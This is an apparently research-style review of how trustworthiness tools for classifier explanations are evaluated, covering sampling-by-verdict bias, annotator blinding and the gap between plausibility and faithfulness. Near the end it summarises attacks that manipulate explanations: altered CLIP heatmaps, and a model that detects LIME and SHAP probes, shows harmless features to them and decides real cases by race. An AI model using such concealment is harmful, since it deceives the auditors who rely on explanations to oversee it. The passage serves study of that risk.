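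The order of the cases may matter more than their overall proportions. Participants in Levari and colleagues' study kept a steady standard as long as the share of blue dots was constant. In TOWER's final set, the annotators labelled 14% of the Amazon reviews untrustworthy but none of the tweets. If they worked through one dataset after another, untrustworthy cases would have suddenly disappeared when they moved from the reviews to the tweets. Shuffling the datasets together would avoid this, but neither Cho and colleagues nor Nguyen Tung and colleagues report the order.

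Training can also affect later labels. In the skin-lesion study, people who had completed a series of images with rare targets and feedback remained more cautious in the next series. Nguyen Tung and colleagues trained their participants but do not describe the training examples. If the training included correct answers and hardly any untrustworthy explanations, it could have made participants reluctant to reject explanations. Researchers should therefore report the proportions in both the training examples and the test set.

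### The bias from sampling by verdict

Choosing cases by the tool's verdict also distorts the tool's scores, even if every label is correct. Recall is the share of all untrustworthy predictions that the tool calls untrustworthy. Precision is the share of the tool's "untrustworthy" verdicts that are correct. It is a different measure from the explanation precision used to build TOKI's benchmark.

Suppose that a tool with only two verdicts calls 10% of 8,000 predictions untrustworthy. Researchers draw 200 cases at random from each verdict and have people label them:

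| | Tool says untrustworthy | Tool says trustworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Labelled sample | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Untrustworthy in the sample | 28 (14%) | 8 (4%) | 36 |
| Estimated untrustworthy in all predictions | 112 | 288 | 400 |

In the sample, the tool finds 28 of the 36 untrustworthy cases, so its recall appears to be 0.78. But the sample contains a quarter of the predictions the tool flagged and only one in 36 of the others. The 8 cases the tool missed therefore stand for 288 in the full set, while the 28 it found stand for only 112. The recall over all 8,000 predictions is 112 / 400 = 0.28. A developer who relied on 0.78 would believe that the tool finds most of the untrustworthy predictions, when it misses almost three quarters of them.

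Precision is 0.14 in both calculations because it depends only on the flagged predictions, which the researchers drew at random. The sample understates the tool's performance on trustworthy predictions. The tool accepts 192 of the 364 trustworthy cases in the sample (53%), but about 6,912 of the 7,600 in the full set (91%).

Testing a second tool on the same 400 cases would not even give a reliable estimate of its precision. Untrustworthy cases make up 9% of the sample but only 5% of all predictions. Suppose the second tool flags 80% of the untrustworthy predictions and 10% of the trustworthy ones, regardless of whether the first tool flagged them. Its precision would then be 0.44 in the sample but 0.30 in the full set. Anyone using TOWER's dataset to test a newer tool would have to allow for this difference.

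### Weighting the results back

The remedy is to weight each verdict by its frequency in the full set. Let N₁ be the number of predictions that the tool flagged and N₀ the number that it did not. If u₁ and u₀ are the shares that people labelled untrustworthy in the two groups, then

recall = N₁u₁ / (N₁u₁ + N₀u₀).

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983 for medical tests. Doctors often order a definitive examination mainly for patients with a positive result, so a study of the examined patients includes too few of the cases that the test missed. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to examine someone does not depend on whether that person has the disease.

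For a trustworthiness tool, the corresponding assumption is that the labelled cases represent all cases with the same verdict. Drawing cases at random from each verdict satisfies this assumption, but discarding some of them afterwards may violate it. If the guess-first step removes untrustworthy predictions more often than trustworthy ones, the values of u₁ and u₀ calculated from the remaining cases will be too low, and weighting won't correct them.

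Weighting also shows how uncertain the recall is. In the example, recall depends heavily on the 8 untrustworthy cases among the 200 unflagged ones, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.45. Sampling by verdict is still reasonable, provided that recall is not calculated as if the sample were random. A random sample of 400 predictions would contain only about 40 flagged ones, so the precision would be much less certain, and the interval for recall would be slightly wider, about 0.13 to 0.49.

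Cho and colleagues report a recall of 0.48 for untrustworthy predictions, which is 10 of the 21 in the labelled set. This figure may be too high or too low, and readers can't correct it because the paper doesn't report how many of the 8,000 predictions received each verdict. If TOWER called 10% of them untrustworthy, 60% trustworthy and 30% undefined, the shares in the breakdown above would give a recall of about 0.29. If it called 40% untrustworthy, 30% trustworthy and 30% undefined, recall would be about 0.68.

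A paper that samples by verdict should therefore publish:

- the number of predictions with each verdict in the full set, counting only those that the classifier got right
- the number it sampled from each verdict, and whether the draw was random
- the number it discarded from each verdict, with the reasons
- the number of final labels of each kind for each verdict.

If the sampling rates also differ between datasets, readers need these figures for each dataset. TOKI's 245 direct labels don't need this correction because they came from a random sample, although discarding cases may still have biased them.

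### Planting untrustworthy cases

Researchers can also produce more untrustworthy cases themselves. Cho and colleagues could have given the annotators some explanations from the classifiers they had trained on noisy data, such as data in which the same sentence was added to every text of a class.

Planted cases don't depend on the tool's verdicts, so they can include faults that the tool misses. They also provide a check on the annotators. If the classifier's answer changes when someone removes the added sentence, the prediction relied on it. An annotator who accepts an explanation full of words from that sentence has probably overlooked the fault, and her other labels deserve less confidence.

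Each prediction needs this check because a flawed classifier doesn't always use the flaw. When Cho and colleagues added such sentences to all the training texts from the newsgroups, TOWER's trustworthiness score fell by 0.47 for random forest classifiers but only by 0.10 for naive Bayes classifiers. TOWER is an imperfect measure, but the difference suggests that some of these classifiers still relied largely on sensible words.

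A more serious disadvantage is that invented faults may be easier to notice than real ones. An unrelated sentence at the end of a review looks odd, and an annotator who sees it several times will learn to recognise it. The message headers in the newsgroup data would be more natural, because they caused a real fault in the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined. In either case, researchers should score planted cases separately. They choose how many to include and how obvious to make them, so they can't use these cases to estimate how often a tool succeeds on ordinary predictions.

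Planting also changes how common untrustworthy cases seem to the annotators. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare letters when a visual search test included planted targets with feedback, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the rare letters. Annotators who practise on irrelevant sentences might therefore get no better at noticing a classifier's reliance on punctuation.

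Planting untrustworthy cases may also lead annotators to reject more trustworthy explanations. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tested seven remedies for missed targets. Only short periods with frequent targets and feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. In a set where most explanations are trustworthy, even a small increase in false alarms could add more wrong rejections than right ones. Planting may not add much if two people already judge each case. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people check the images.

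### Telling annotators that proportions vary

Researchers could tell annotators that the proportions vary and that a batch may contain no untrustworthy cases. This takes no extra work and removes the obvious target for annotators who would otherwise aim for half or a third. It should work better than TOWER's slack, as long as the annotators can't learn the ratio some other way.

Telling annotators the proportions is unlikely to prevent the less deliberate effects. Levari and colleagues' participants widened their categories even when they knew the proportions would change and even when they were paid to stay consistent. Instructing annotators to ignore the proportions is unreliable for the same reason.

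Varying the proportions from batch to batch could make matters worse, because changes over time caused people's standards to shift in these experiments. It would be safer to vary the proportions between annotators and keep them constant for each one. For example, two groups could label the same 100 explanations, with many planted cases mixed in for one group and few for the other. If the groups rejected different shares of those 100 explanations, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much the proportions had influenced the labels.

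## Annotators who know the tool

Annotators can know much more about a study than its ratio of trustworthy to untrustworthy cases. TOWER's three annotators co-wrote the paper that presents the tool. Their knowledge of it could have influenced their labels, and the only safeguard was an instruction to disregard what they knew. Psychologists have often tested whether people can follow such instructions, and have mostly found that people follow them poorly.

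### Four kinds of knowledge

An annotator may know how the tool works, which verdict it gave on the case she is labelling, what result the researchers hope for, and which class the classifier predicted. All four can influence her label, though not always in the tool's favour.

An annotator who knows how the tool works may start to judge explanations by its rule. Suppose a classifier correctly calls a hotel review negative because of the word "cockroach". Most people would consider this an excellent reason. But "cockroach" isn't especially close in meaning to "negative", so a tool that compares words with class names may well reject the explanation. An annotator who has spent months working on such comparisons may reject it too, which raises the tool's score even though an ordinary reader would accept the explanation. She may also overcorrect and accept doubtful explanations because she suspects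 that the tool would reject them, which lowers its score.

If she knows the verdict, she can follow it whenever she is unsure. Let a be the share of cases in which her own judgement would match the verdict, and s the share in which she adopts the verdict without judging for herself. The measured agreement is then

s + (1 − s) · a.

With s at 10%, a tool whose true agreement is 40% appears to have 46%, while a tool at 90% appears to have 91%. Copying therefore inflates measured agreement most for bad tools. If annotators see the verdicts of only one of two competing tools, that tool also gains an unfair advantage.

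An annotator who hopes a tool will do well can favor it in her labels only if she knows its verdicts or can guess them. Knowing the tool's rule can let her guess the verdicts even when the researchers hide them. Annotators may also want a tool to do badly, for example when the developers of a new tool label the data on which they will test an older one.

Annotators need to see the predicted class to judge the words, but researchers can hide whether the prediction is correct. TOWER's and TOKI's final sets contain only correct predictions, and an annotator who knows that the classifier was right may judge its reasons more leniently. If leniency changes ten labels from untrustworthy to trustworthy, a tool that accepted all ten explanations gains ten matches, and a tool that rejected them all loses ten. Researchers could mix in some incorrect predictions and leave them out of the scoring, so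 that annotators couldn't assume the classifier was right.

### What the annotators of TOWER and TOKI knew

| | TOWER | TOKI's direct labels |
|---|---|---|
| How the tool works | Known | Not reported |
| The tool's verdict on the case | Not reported | Not reported |
| The result the researchers hoped for | Known, since the annotators were authors | Not reported |
| The predicted class | Easy to infer after a correct guess | Shown after the guess |

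Cho and colleagues do not say who told the annotators to use only their human intuition. Three of the paper's four authors did the labelling, so they probably gave themselves this instruction.

Cho and colleagues used TOWER's verdicts to select the 501 cases, so the verdicts existed before the labelling began. The researchers do not say whether the annotators could look up the verdicts, or whether any annotator had seen some of them while selecting the cases.

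Nguyen Tung and colleagues say only that TOKI's annotators were "trained participants". These participants may have been outsiders who had never heard of TOKI, which would be a clear improvement on TOWER. But if the training included the paper's criterion for plausibility, relatedness to the predicted class, the participants learned the tool's rule even if nobody mentioned the tool.

This possibility also affects how to read the participants' tendency to reject predictions in which unrelated words had very high importance scores. That tendency supports TOKI's decision to weigh words by importance only if the participants came to this standard by themselves, rather than learning it in training.

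### Whether people can disregard what they know

In a well-known 1975 study, Fischhoff asked participants to read accounts of historical and clinical cases, each with several possible outcomes, and estimate how likely each outcome had been. Participants who were first told how a case had supposedly ended considered that ending more likely than participants who weren't told, an effect known as hindsight bias. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants who had been told the ending to answer as if they didn't know it, and they still overestimated its probability.

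An experiment by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber in 1989 comes closer to what TOWER's annotators had to do. One group forecast the earnings of real companies. Another group, who knew the actual earnings, had to estimate those forecasts. Knowing the earnings didn't help, and they were paid more if they ignored them, but their estimates were still biased towards the actual earnings. Camerer and his co-authors called this the curse of knowledge. When participants traded in a market, the bias fell by about half.

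The instruction to use "only human intuition" similarly requires annotators who know TOWER to judge as if they didn't. They had a good reason to comply, since honest labels were in their scientific interest, but Camerer's participants also had a good reason, since they were paid for succeeding.

Jurors face the same problem when a judge tells them to ignore evidence they have already heard. In 2006 Steblay and colleagues combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to disregard it did not reliably cancel the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

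None of these experiments involved explanations of classifiers, where the size of the effect could be very different. A confession that a judge rules inadmissible still seems relevant to whether the defendant is guilty, so a juror may not want to ignore it. An annotator has no such reason to keep using TOWER's rule. But a juror knows exactly what to ignore, whereas an annotator may not notice that she is using the rule. The rule that good reasons are words related to the class is close to common sense, and someone who has worked with it for months may mistake it for her own intuition. The instruction probably prevented deliberate use of the rule but did much less to prevent unnoticed use.

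### Measured effects of missing blinding

Medical researchers have measured how knowing which treatment a patient received affects assessors' judgements of the outcome. In 2012 Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed randomised trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient had improved. The main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes required subjective judgement.

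They compared odds ratios, which are the odds of a bad outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. The odds are the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number who did not. A lower ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the ratio from blinded ones (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the benefit by about 36%, although the individual trials varied greatly and some showed the opposite.

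A few wrong judgements can produce a bias of this size. Suppose that 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 control patients have a bad outcome, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. If an unblinded assessor wrongly records five of the bad outcomes in the treated group as good and five of the good outcomes in the control group as bad, she gets 0.44, about a third lower. She still agrees with an accurate blinded assessor on 95% of the patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues found the same pattern in the trials, where the two kinds of assessor mostly agreed and a few misclassified patients caused the bias. High agreement between an insider and an outsider is therefore weak evidence that the insider's labels are unbiased.

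The comparison with TOWER is limited, because an assessor who knows which patients received the new drug also knows which judgements will favour it. An annotator would be in the same position only if they knew the verdict on each case. An annotator who knows only the rule has to guess the verdict, and TOWER's embeddings are erratic enough that even its authors would often guess wrong.

Rules for studies of diagnostic tests treat the problem as a standard source of bias. In their terms, a trustworthiness tool is the index test and the human labels are the reference standard. Reviewers who use QUADAS-2, a 2011 checklist for judging such studies, check whether the assessors interpreted the reference standard without knowing the results of the index test. STARD, a reporting guideline revised in 2015, requires authors to state whether the assessors had access to those results. The TOWER and TOKI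 papers don't state whether their annotators knew the tool's results, so a reviewer using QUADAS-2 would have to answer "unclear".

For trustworthiness labels, even these rules are too lenient. They cover the results of the index test but not knowledge of how it works. That makes sense in medicine, because a pathologist who knows how a blood test works can't infer its result from a tissue sample. But TOWER's annotators saw the same list of words that TOWER had processed, so even if the verdicts were hidden, anyone who knew its rule could try to reproduce them from the list.

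### Annotators who see a suggestion

More recent experiments have tested what happens when annotators see a model's answer before giving their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. The excerpts included 200 from New York and 200 from Boston, and five people labelled each one in each condition. The control groups saw no suggestions. Other groups saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as a list under the text, as a list disclosed as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted in the form.

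A theme counted as present if at least three of the five annotators chose it. When annotators saw suggestions, these majority labels overlapped more with the model's labels, and the distribution of labels changed significantly. Schroeder and colleagues used these labels as ground truth to score the same model, and it scored significantly higher than it did against labels made without suggestions, although the model had not improved. Voting did not remove the influence of the suggestions, because all five annotators had seen the same one.

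Researchers who check only for careless work would miss the bias. Annotators who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and failed checks of basic understanding no more often than the others. They were not faster either. In the New York data they took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though some of the extra time may have gone to a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful annotators found them.

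The task was subjective, and agreement between annotators was low to medium in a preliminary test. Suggestions could therefore probably influence the annotators more than they could in a task with obvious answers. But judging an explanation is also subjective, and a tool's wrong verdict would have the most influence in doubtful cases.

Suggested labels can affect annotators differently depending on their attitude to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed labels filled in by an AI system. People with more negative attitudes towards AI and automation corrected the labels more often, but they also changed more labels that had been right, even though the task was objective. A tool's developers presumably think well of it and would correct fewer of its labels, while sceptical outsiders who see its verdicts may reject too many. Showing the verdicts can therefore bias the labels even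 when the annotators are outsiders.

### Why TOWER's low score does not rule out bias

TOWER contradicted 198 of its own authors' 328 labels. If they had been biased in its favour, one might expect more agreement. They also published this bad result, which is some evidence of their honesty. They can't have copied TOWER's verdicts on a large scale, because they accepted 293 explanations while TOWER accepted only 127.

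This is good evidence against a strong bias in TOWER's favour, but a weaker one could easily be present. A low score may still be higher than it should be, and nobody knows what TOWER would have scored against outsiders' labels. Only 21 explanations were labelled "untrustworthy", so changing three labels, less than 1% of the set, could matter. TOWER rejected 10 of the 21, a recall of 0.48. If outsiders would have accepted three of those ten, recall would have been 7 / 18, or 0.39. If the authors had instead been too careful not to favour TOWER, and had accepted three explanations that TOWER rejected and outsiders would also have rejected, recall against outsiders' labels would have been 13 / 24, or 0.54.

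The labels could also be biased towards TOWER's hypothesis about related words without helping the tool much. The annotators may have judged explanations by relatedness as people understand it, while TOWER measured relatedness with embeddings and thresholds that often got it wrong. In the hotel example, an annotator who knows the hypothesis might decide that "cockroach" is related to a negative review, accept the explanation, and so contradict TOWER. TOWER would then score badly even though every label was based on its hypothesis.

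Cho and colleagues suggest that their hypothesis is valid and promising despite the poor result. But labels from people who hold the hypothesis can't test it independently. A better tool built on the same hypothesis would score well against those labels whether or not the hypothesis is right.

### Designs that do not rely on self-control

The simplest improvement is to recruit annotators who have no connection with the tool. Their instructions need as much care as their selection, because a question such as "Are these words related to the class?" gives them the rule. Asking "Would these words be good reasons for putting the text in this class?" lets them apply their own standard. Practice examples can also reveal the rule if the people who choose them know the tool.

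Labels that existed before the tool offer even better protection, because the tool could not have influenced the annotators. This is a strength of TOKI's benchmark, where about 97% of cases rest on human judgements from earlier studies. But TOKI's developers chose the rules for converting those judgements into labels, and that choice could introduce the same bias. Here too, it would be safest to fix the rules before seeing any of TOKI's verdicts.

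Old labels can also influence the tool. Nguyen Tung and colleagues tried several values on the benchmark for the threshold that decides which words become keywords, and chose 0.3 because it gave the best balance across the datasets. They then reported TOKI's scores on the same benchmark using that value. QUADAS-2 also includes a question about whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance. The effect is probably small, because a single number was chosen for about 8,000 cases and the best values for the individual datasets all lay between 0.2 and 0.4. Choosing the threshold on separate data would have removed the doubt.

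An early date doesn't make labels an independent test of a tool if the same people worked on both. TOWER's 328 labels are older than the TOKI paper, but three of TOWER's four authors also wrote that paper, so at least two of the three annotators were among its authors. Both tools also rest on the same hypothesis.

Hiding the verdicts takes almost no effort. The researchers can run the tool after the labels are final or, if they need the verdicts for sampling, have a colleague keep them until then. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen took this precaution in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) when they checked an automated score for how well retrieved documents support the claims in an answer. Two experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 1 without seeing each other's scores or the automated ones, and had written instructions not to consult either. The experts' scores correlated at 0.96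 with each other, and at 0.83 and 0.77 with the automated score.

An instruction not to consult a score is much easier to follow than TOWER's instruction to disregard a rule, because people can avoid opening a file but can't choose to forget a rule. The experts used the same scoring rubric as the automated judge, so the high correlations show that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but not whether the rubric is good. Levy and colleagues compared 122 configurations of a question-answering system, so their sample of 50 answers came to fewer than one per configuration. They conclude that the check supports the scores of individual answers but not the ranking of the configurations.

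Annotators can sometimes infer hidden verdicts from how researchers chose the cases. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, used five language models to judge whether the source text supported each sentence of a summary. To measure the models' errors, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 randomly chosen summaries without seeing the models' predictions or the existing labels. The design is sound because the random choice of summaries gave no clue to either.

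In a second review, an annotator relabelled 78 sentences from summaries that people had earlier accepted. All five models had labelled every one of these sentences unsupported, and the annotator agreed on 61 (78%). But an annotator who knew how the sentences had been chosen would also have known the models' verdict on each one. Mixing in sentences that the models had accepted would have prevented this. TOWER's selection is better in this respect because it balanced the three verdicts.

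### Comparing an author with an outsider

If insiders have to do the labelling, for instance because the subject requires rare expertise, an outsider can label some of the same cases. He, Srinivasan and colleagues did this in *Believing without Seeing* (2025) for two automated scores of explanations from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. One score, visual fidelity, measures how many of the visual details in an explanation are in the image. The other, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer over the alternatives.

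Two experts independently judged 100 randomly selected examples. One was an author of the paper, and the other did not know the paper or the dataset. He and colleagues converted the automated scores to yes or no at a cut-off of 0.5 and calculated Cohen's kappa:

| | Visual fidelity | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Author and automated score | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Outsider and automated score | 0.49 | 0.39 |
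| Author and outsider | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The author agreed slightly more with the automated score both times, as one would expect if inside knowledge had some influence. The differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance, and He and colleagues describe the comparison only as an internal sanity check. To see what it could have detected, suppose that every rater, including the automated score, said yes to half of the examples. A kappa of 0.68 then means that the author and the outsider agreed on 84 examples and differed on 16. Since there are only two possible answers, the automated score matches exactly one of them whenever they differ, so the comparison depends entirely on how often it matched each person on those 16 examples.

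A gap of 0.02 in kappa corresponds to a difference of about one example, so the 16 examples on which the two people differed were split nearly evenly. For the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, one of them would have had to match the automated score on at least 13 of the 16, a gap of about 0.20. For contrastiveness, they differed on about 27 examples, and a significant result would have required a split of at least 20 to 7, a gap of about 0.26.

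The approximate 95% confidence intervals for the author's advantage run from −0.14 to 0.18 for visual fidelity and from −0.15 to 0.25 for contrastiveness, so the data are compatible with no bias, a substantial bias towards the automated score, or a moderate bias against it. Uneven proportions of yes and no would generally make the intervals wider. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap in contrastiveness, the study would have needed about 850 examples if the gap were 0.10 and about 3,400 if it were 0.05.

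The comparison also has only one person on each side, so a difference could come from inside knowledge or from other differences between the two people, and more examples would not show which. The author might be stricter, more experienced or more careful than the outsider, and any of these could change how often each matches the automated score. A fair comparison needs several insiders and several outsiders.

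Better still, researchers could recruit 20 outsiders, have ten of them, chosen at random, read a description of the tool, and ask all 20 to label the same explanations. Because the ten are chosen at random, a consistent difference between the groups must come from the description. The result would probably understate the bias of real insiders, who have spent months with the tool and want it to succeed. But it would be the first direct measurement of how much knowing a tool's rule changes trustworthiness labels. A third group could read the description along with TOWER's instruction to disregard it, which would test whether the instruction works.

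A random sample of 100 TOWER cases would be too small, because it would contain only about six that the authors labelled untrustworthy. Outsiders could relabel all 328, which would take each of them about 16 hours at three minutes per case. Relabelling only the 21 rejected explanations would be quicker but misleading. Some of those labels are probably ordinary mistakes, so outsiders would reject fewer than 21 even if the authors were unbiased. Outsiders would also need to relabel accepted explanations, to find any that the authors accepted by mistake.

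### Checking whether the blinding held

Annotators may work out what researchers have tried to hide. To check, researchers can ask annotators after the last case what they think the tool does, what result the study is supposed to show, and which verdict the tool gave on some of the cases. Asking earlier would make annotators think about the tool while labelling.

Clinical researchers often summarise such guesses with an index that Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004. In its simplest form it is

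(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers,

where "don't know" counts as an answer but not as a guess. The index is 0 if people guess at random and 1 if they are always right. Suppose an annotator answers for 50 cases and gets 30 right and 10 wrong, with 10 answers of "don't know". Her index is 20 / 50 = 0.40, which looks as if the blinding had failed.

But she may know nothing about the verdicts. If she believes that the tool is good, she will guess that it agreed with her, and she will be right whenever it did. If the tool agreed with her on 30 of those 40 cases, the index will be 0.40 without any leak. The same problem occurs in drug trials, where patients who recover tend to guess, correctly, that they received the effective drug. The CONSORT guideline for reporting trials dropped its item on such checks in 2010 because of doubts about what they can show.

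For a trustworthiness tool, the cases where the verdict contradicts the annotator's label are more informative than those where they agree. An annotator who assumes that the tool shares her opinion will guess the verdict wrong in every such case. If she often guesses right, she either saw the verdicts or understands the rule well enough to predict where it departs from her own judgement. Researchers can find out which by asking her to explain a few of her guesses. Such explanations don't show that an annotator used her knowledge of the tool while labelling, but they identify the annotators whose labels researchers should compare with those of people who guessed no better than chance.

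## Why a plausible explanation can still misdescribe the model

Blinding annotators to the tool keeps them from applying its rule, but they still can't look inside the classifier. They see only the list of words that LIME produced. If the list is wrong about the classifier, even a careful, unbiased annotator can give the wrong label.

### What a label of "trustworthy" depends on

The reasoning from a label to a conclusion about the classifier has four steps:

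1. The annotator sees the text, the predicted class and a list of words with scores.
2. She judges whether those words would be good reasons for choosing the class.
3. If she accepts them, the classifier had good reasons, provided that it really relied on those words.
4. The prediction is therefore trustworthy only if the explanation is faithful.

An annotator is well placed to judge step 2, but nothing she sees tells her whether the condition in step 3 holds.

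Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness. People who rate an explanation compare it with how they would do the task themselves, so they rate its plausibility, whatever the researchers ask them. Comparing explanations with reasons that people marked beforehand has the same fault, because it favours explanations that show what the model should have done. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction will often look odd and would score badly in such a comparison. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either, since a useful explanation can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to decide about a defendant.

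Plausibility may be some evidence of faithfulness on average. If most classifiers rely on sensible words most of the time, a list of sensible words is more likely to be accurate than a list of odd ones. But this reasoning assumes that the classifier is sound, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

### A sensible list for a bad reason, and an odd list for a good one

Suppose a classifier has learned that long product reviews are usually positive. For one review of 60 words, the probability of "positive" starts at 0.25. Each word adds 0.01 by making the review longer, "excellent" adds another 0.05, and "loved" adds another 0.04, which brings the total to 0.94. LIME estimates how the probability changes when words are removed, so it gives "excellent" a score of 0.06, "loved" 0.05, and every other word 0.01.

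An annotator who sees the top ten words finds two very good reasons for the prediction and eight words that hardly count. She would probably accept the prediction, and so would TOKI if it counted only those two words as related, because 0.11 is more than 0.08. But the length of the review contributed 0.60, and the two good words only 0.09. Every score on the list is correct, but the list is misleading because it can't include a property of the whole text.

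Annotators can also make the opposite error and reject a reasonable prediction even when its explanation is faithful. In 2017 Edwards and Holtzman combined earlier studies and found a small correlation between depression and the use of words such as "I" and "me". Giving these words some weight could therefore be justified in a classifier that detects signs of depression. An annotator who doesn't know the research will take them for filler and reject the prediction.

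Her label is correct by TOKI's definition, which requires reasons that people find plausible. But it is wrong if the aim is to find classifiers that will fail on new data, because this pattern also holds outside the training data. By Kästner and colleagues' definition, the correct label depends on who is judging the classifier. A psychologist who knows the research might be justified in believing that the classifier works, while the annotator is not.

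### Why better labelling leaves both errors in place

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 correct predictions rest on bad reasons, and that the explanations sometimes give the wrong impression:

| | The list looks sensible | The list looks odd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier had good reasons | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| The classifier had bad reasons | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that the annotators never misjudge how a list looks. They all accept the same 912 predictions and reject the same 88, so their kappa is 1 and a third annotator has nothing to settle. Blinded outsiders would see the same lists and give the same labels. Researchers who want a more balanced set can include more of the 88 rejected predictions, but this doesn't reveal the 30 faulty ones among those that everyone accepts.

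Even when annotators read the lists without error, their labels miss 30% of the bad predictions (30 cases), and about 20% of their rejections are wrong. A tool that reads the same lists could match the annotators on all 1,000 cases and would then miss the same 30. Its perfect score would hide the problem because the tool and the annotators both rely on misleading lists.

Annotators with special knowledge might correctly label some of the 18 good predictions that look odd, though a majority vote could override them. No annotator could identify the 30 bad predictions from the lists alone.

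### Manipulated explanations

An attack on a model can change the explanation without changing the prediction. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) show this in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* with CLIP, a family of models that match images with descriptions. CLIP divides an image into patches, and the explanation is a heatmap of how closely each patch matches a description. Their attack makes small, repeated changes to the pixels to make the patches match a different description more closely while keeping the overall prediction the same. In one photograph, CLIP still recognises a bench after the attack, but the heatmap shifts towards the ground.

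Across three versions of CLIP and three collections of images, the attack changed the predicted probabilities by at most 0.004. The overlap between the most strongly highlighted patches before and after the attack was between 0.45 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that roughly 62% to 93% of those patches stayed the same. The attack therefore moved a considerable part of the heatmap in some settings and very little in others.

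It is also unclear whether the new heatmaps are unfaithful. In two settings with large shifts, the similarity between CLIP's internal representations of the original and altered images was only about 0.81, where 1 would mean no change in direction. CLIP may have processed the altered images differently and still reached the same answer. If so, the new heatmaps could be partly accurate. The experiment does show that an explanation can change even when the prediction stays the same.

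This attack makes a sound prediction look odd, so an annotator would wrongly reject it. Making a bad prediction look sensible would be worse for trustworthiness testing. Babadi and Karimipour cite 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues did this to LIME and SHAP, using tables of personal data. Both methods use altered copies that look different from real data. Slack and colleagues built a system that recognised the copies and applied a harmless rule to them, but decided real cases by a characteristic such as race. The explanations then listed harmless features.

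Nobody is known to have tampered with the classifiers behind TOWER's or TOKI's explanations, so neither attack is evidence that many of their labels are wrong. But LIME always bases its explanations on texts with words removed, and a classifier may treat these differently from ordinary texts even if nobody designed it to.

### How convincing explanations affect judgement

Cai and colleagues measured how much a plausible explanation can change a judge's verdict when the judge has the means to check it. The judges were 14 AI models assessing answers to questions about images. Without explanations, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% with a plain justification and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect", the models accepted 36–39% after a plausible explanation, compared with 10% after an empty one.

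The explanations also made the models less likely to reject correct answers. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved by about 0.4 towards acceptance, while the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect. Two of the 14 models, however, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations.

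People might react differently than the models did, and TOWER's annotators judged lists of words, not arguments in full sentences. On the other hand, the models could have checked each explanation against the image, while an annotator can check a word list only against the text. The result applies more directly when researchers replace human annotators with AI models.

In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) tested people. Eight participants judged 100 hate speech cases under four conditions:

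- the classification by a BERT model, with no explanation
- an explanation written by a GPT model
- an explanation by GPT that took BERT's classification into account
- an explanation by GPT that also used SHAP's importance scores.

The participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, which gave 9,600 ratings. They rated all three kinds of GPT explanation higher than the classification alone on every scale. When the classification was wrong, their trust was 96–98% as high as when it was right.

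Aziz also found almost no correlation (below 0.03) between the participants' ratings of faithfulness and a measure of "ground-truth" faithfulness. That measure came from the words HateXplain's annotators had marked, so it reflects people's reasons and not the classifier's, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies fully. The low correlation is therefore not direct evidence that people can't recognise a faithful explanation. The finding about trust is more useful because it doesn't depend on those words, although eight participants are too few to show how common such misplaced trust is.

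More faithful explanations can also be less appealing. Sun compared three ways of highlighting a text: single words, pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but in agreeing with human annotations they left out text that the model needed for its prediction. Sun also used two methods to generate written explanations of a fact-checking model's uncertainty. People found the explanations from the less faithful method more helpful.

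Plausibility and faithfulness can improve together. A third method in the same thesis made explanations more faithful, and people liked them slightly better too. But since one can also improve while the other gets worse, researchers who choose an explanation method because annotators like its output may end up with a less faithful one.

### How the two papers deal with the problem

Cho and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that LIME is faithful because it has performed well. Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence of its faithfulness. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so that they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them on average. This properly tested faithfulness because the correct answer came from the classifier. But most of the classifiers behind the human-labelled cases for TOWER and TOKI are pretrained language models,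 which can respond to word order and context in ways that those simple classifiers could not.

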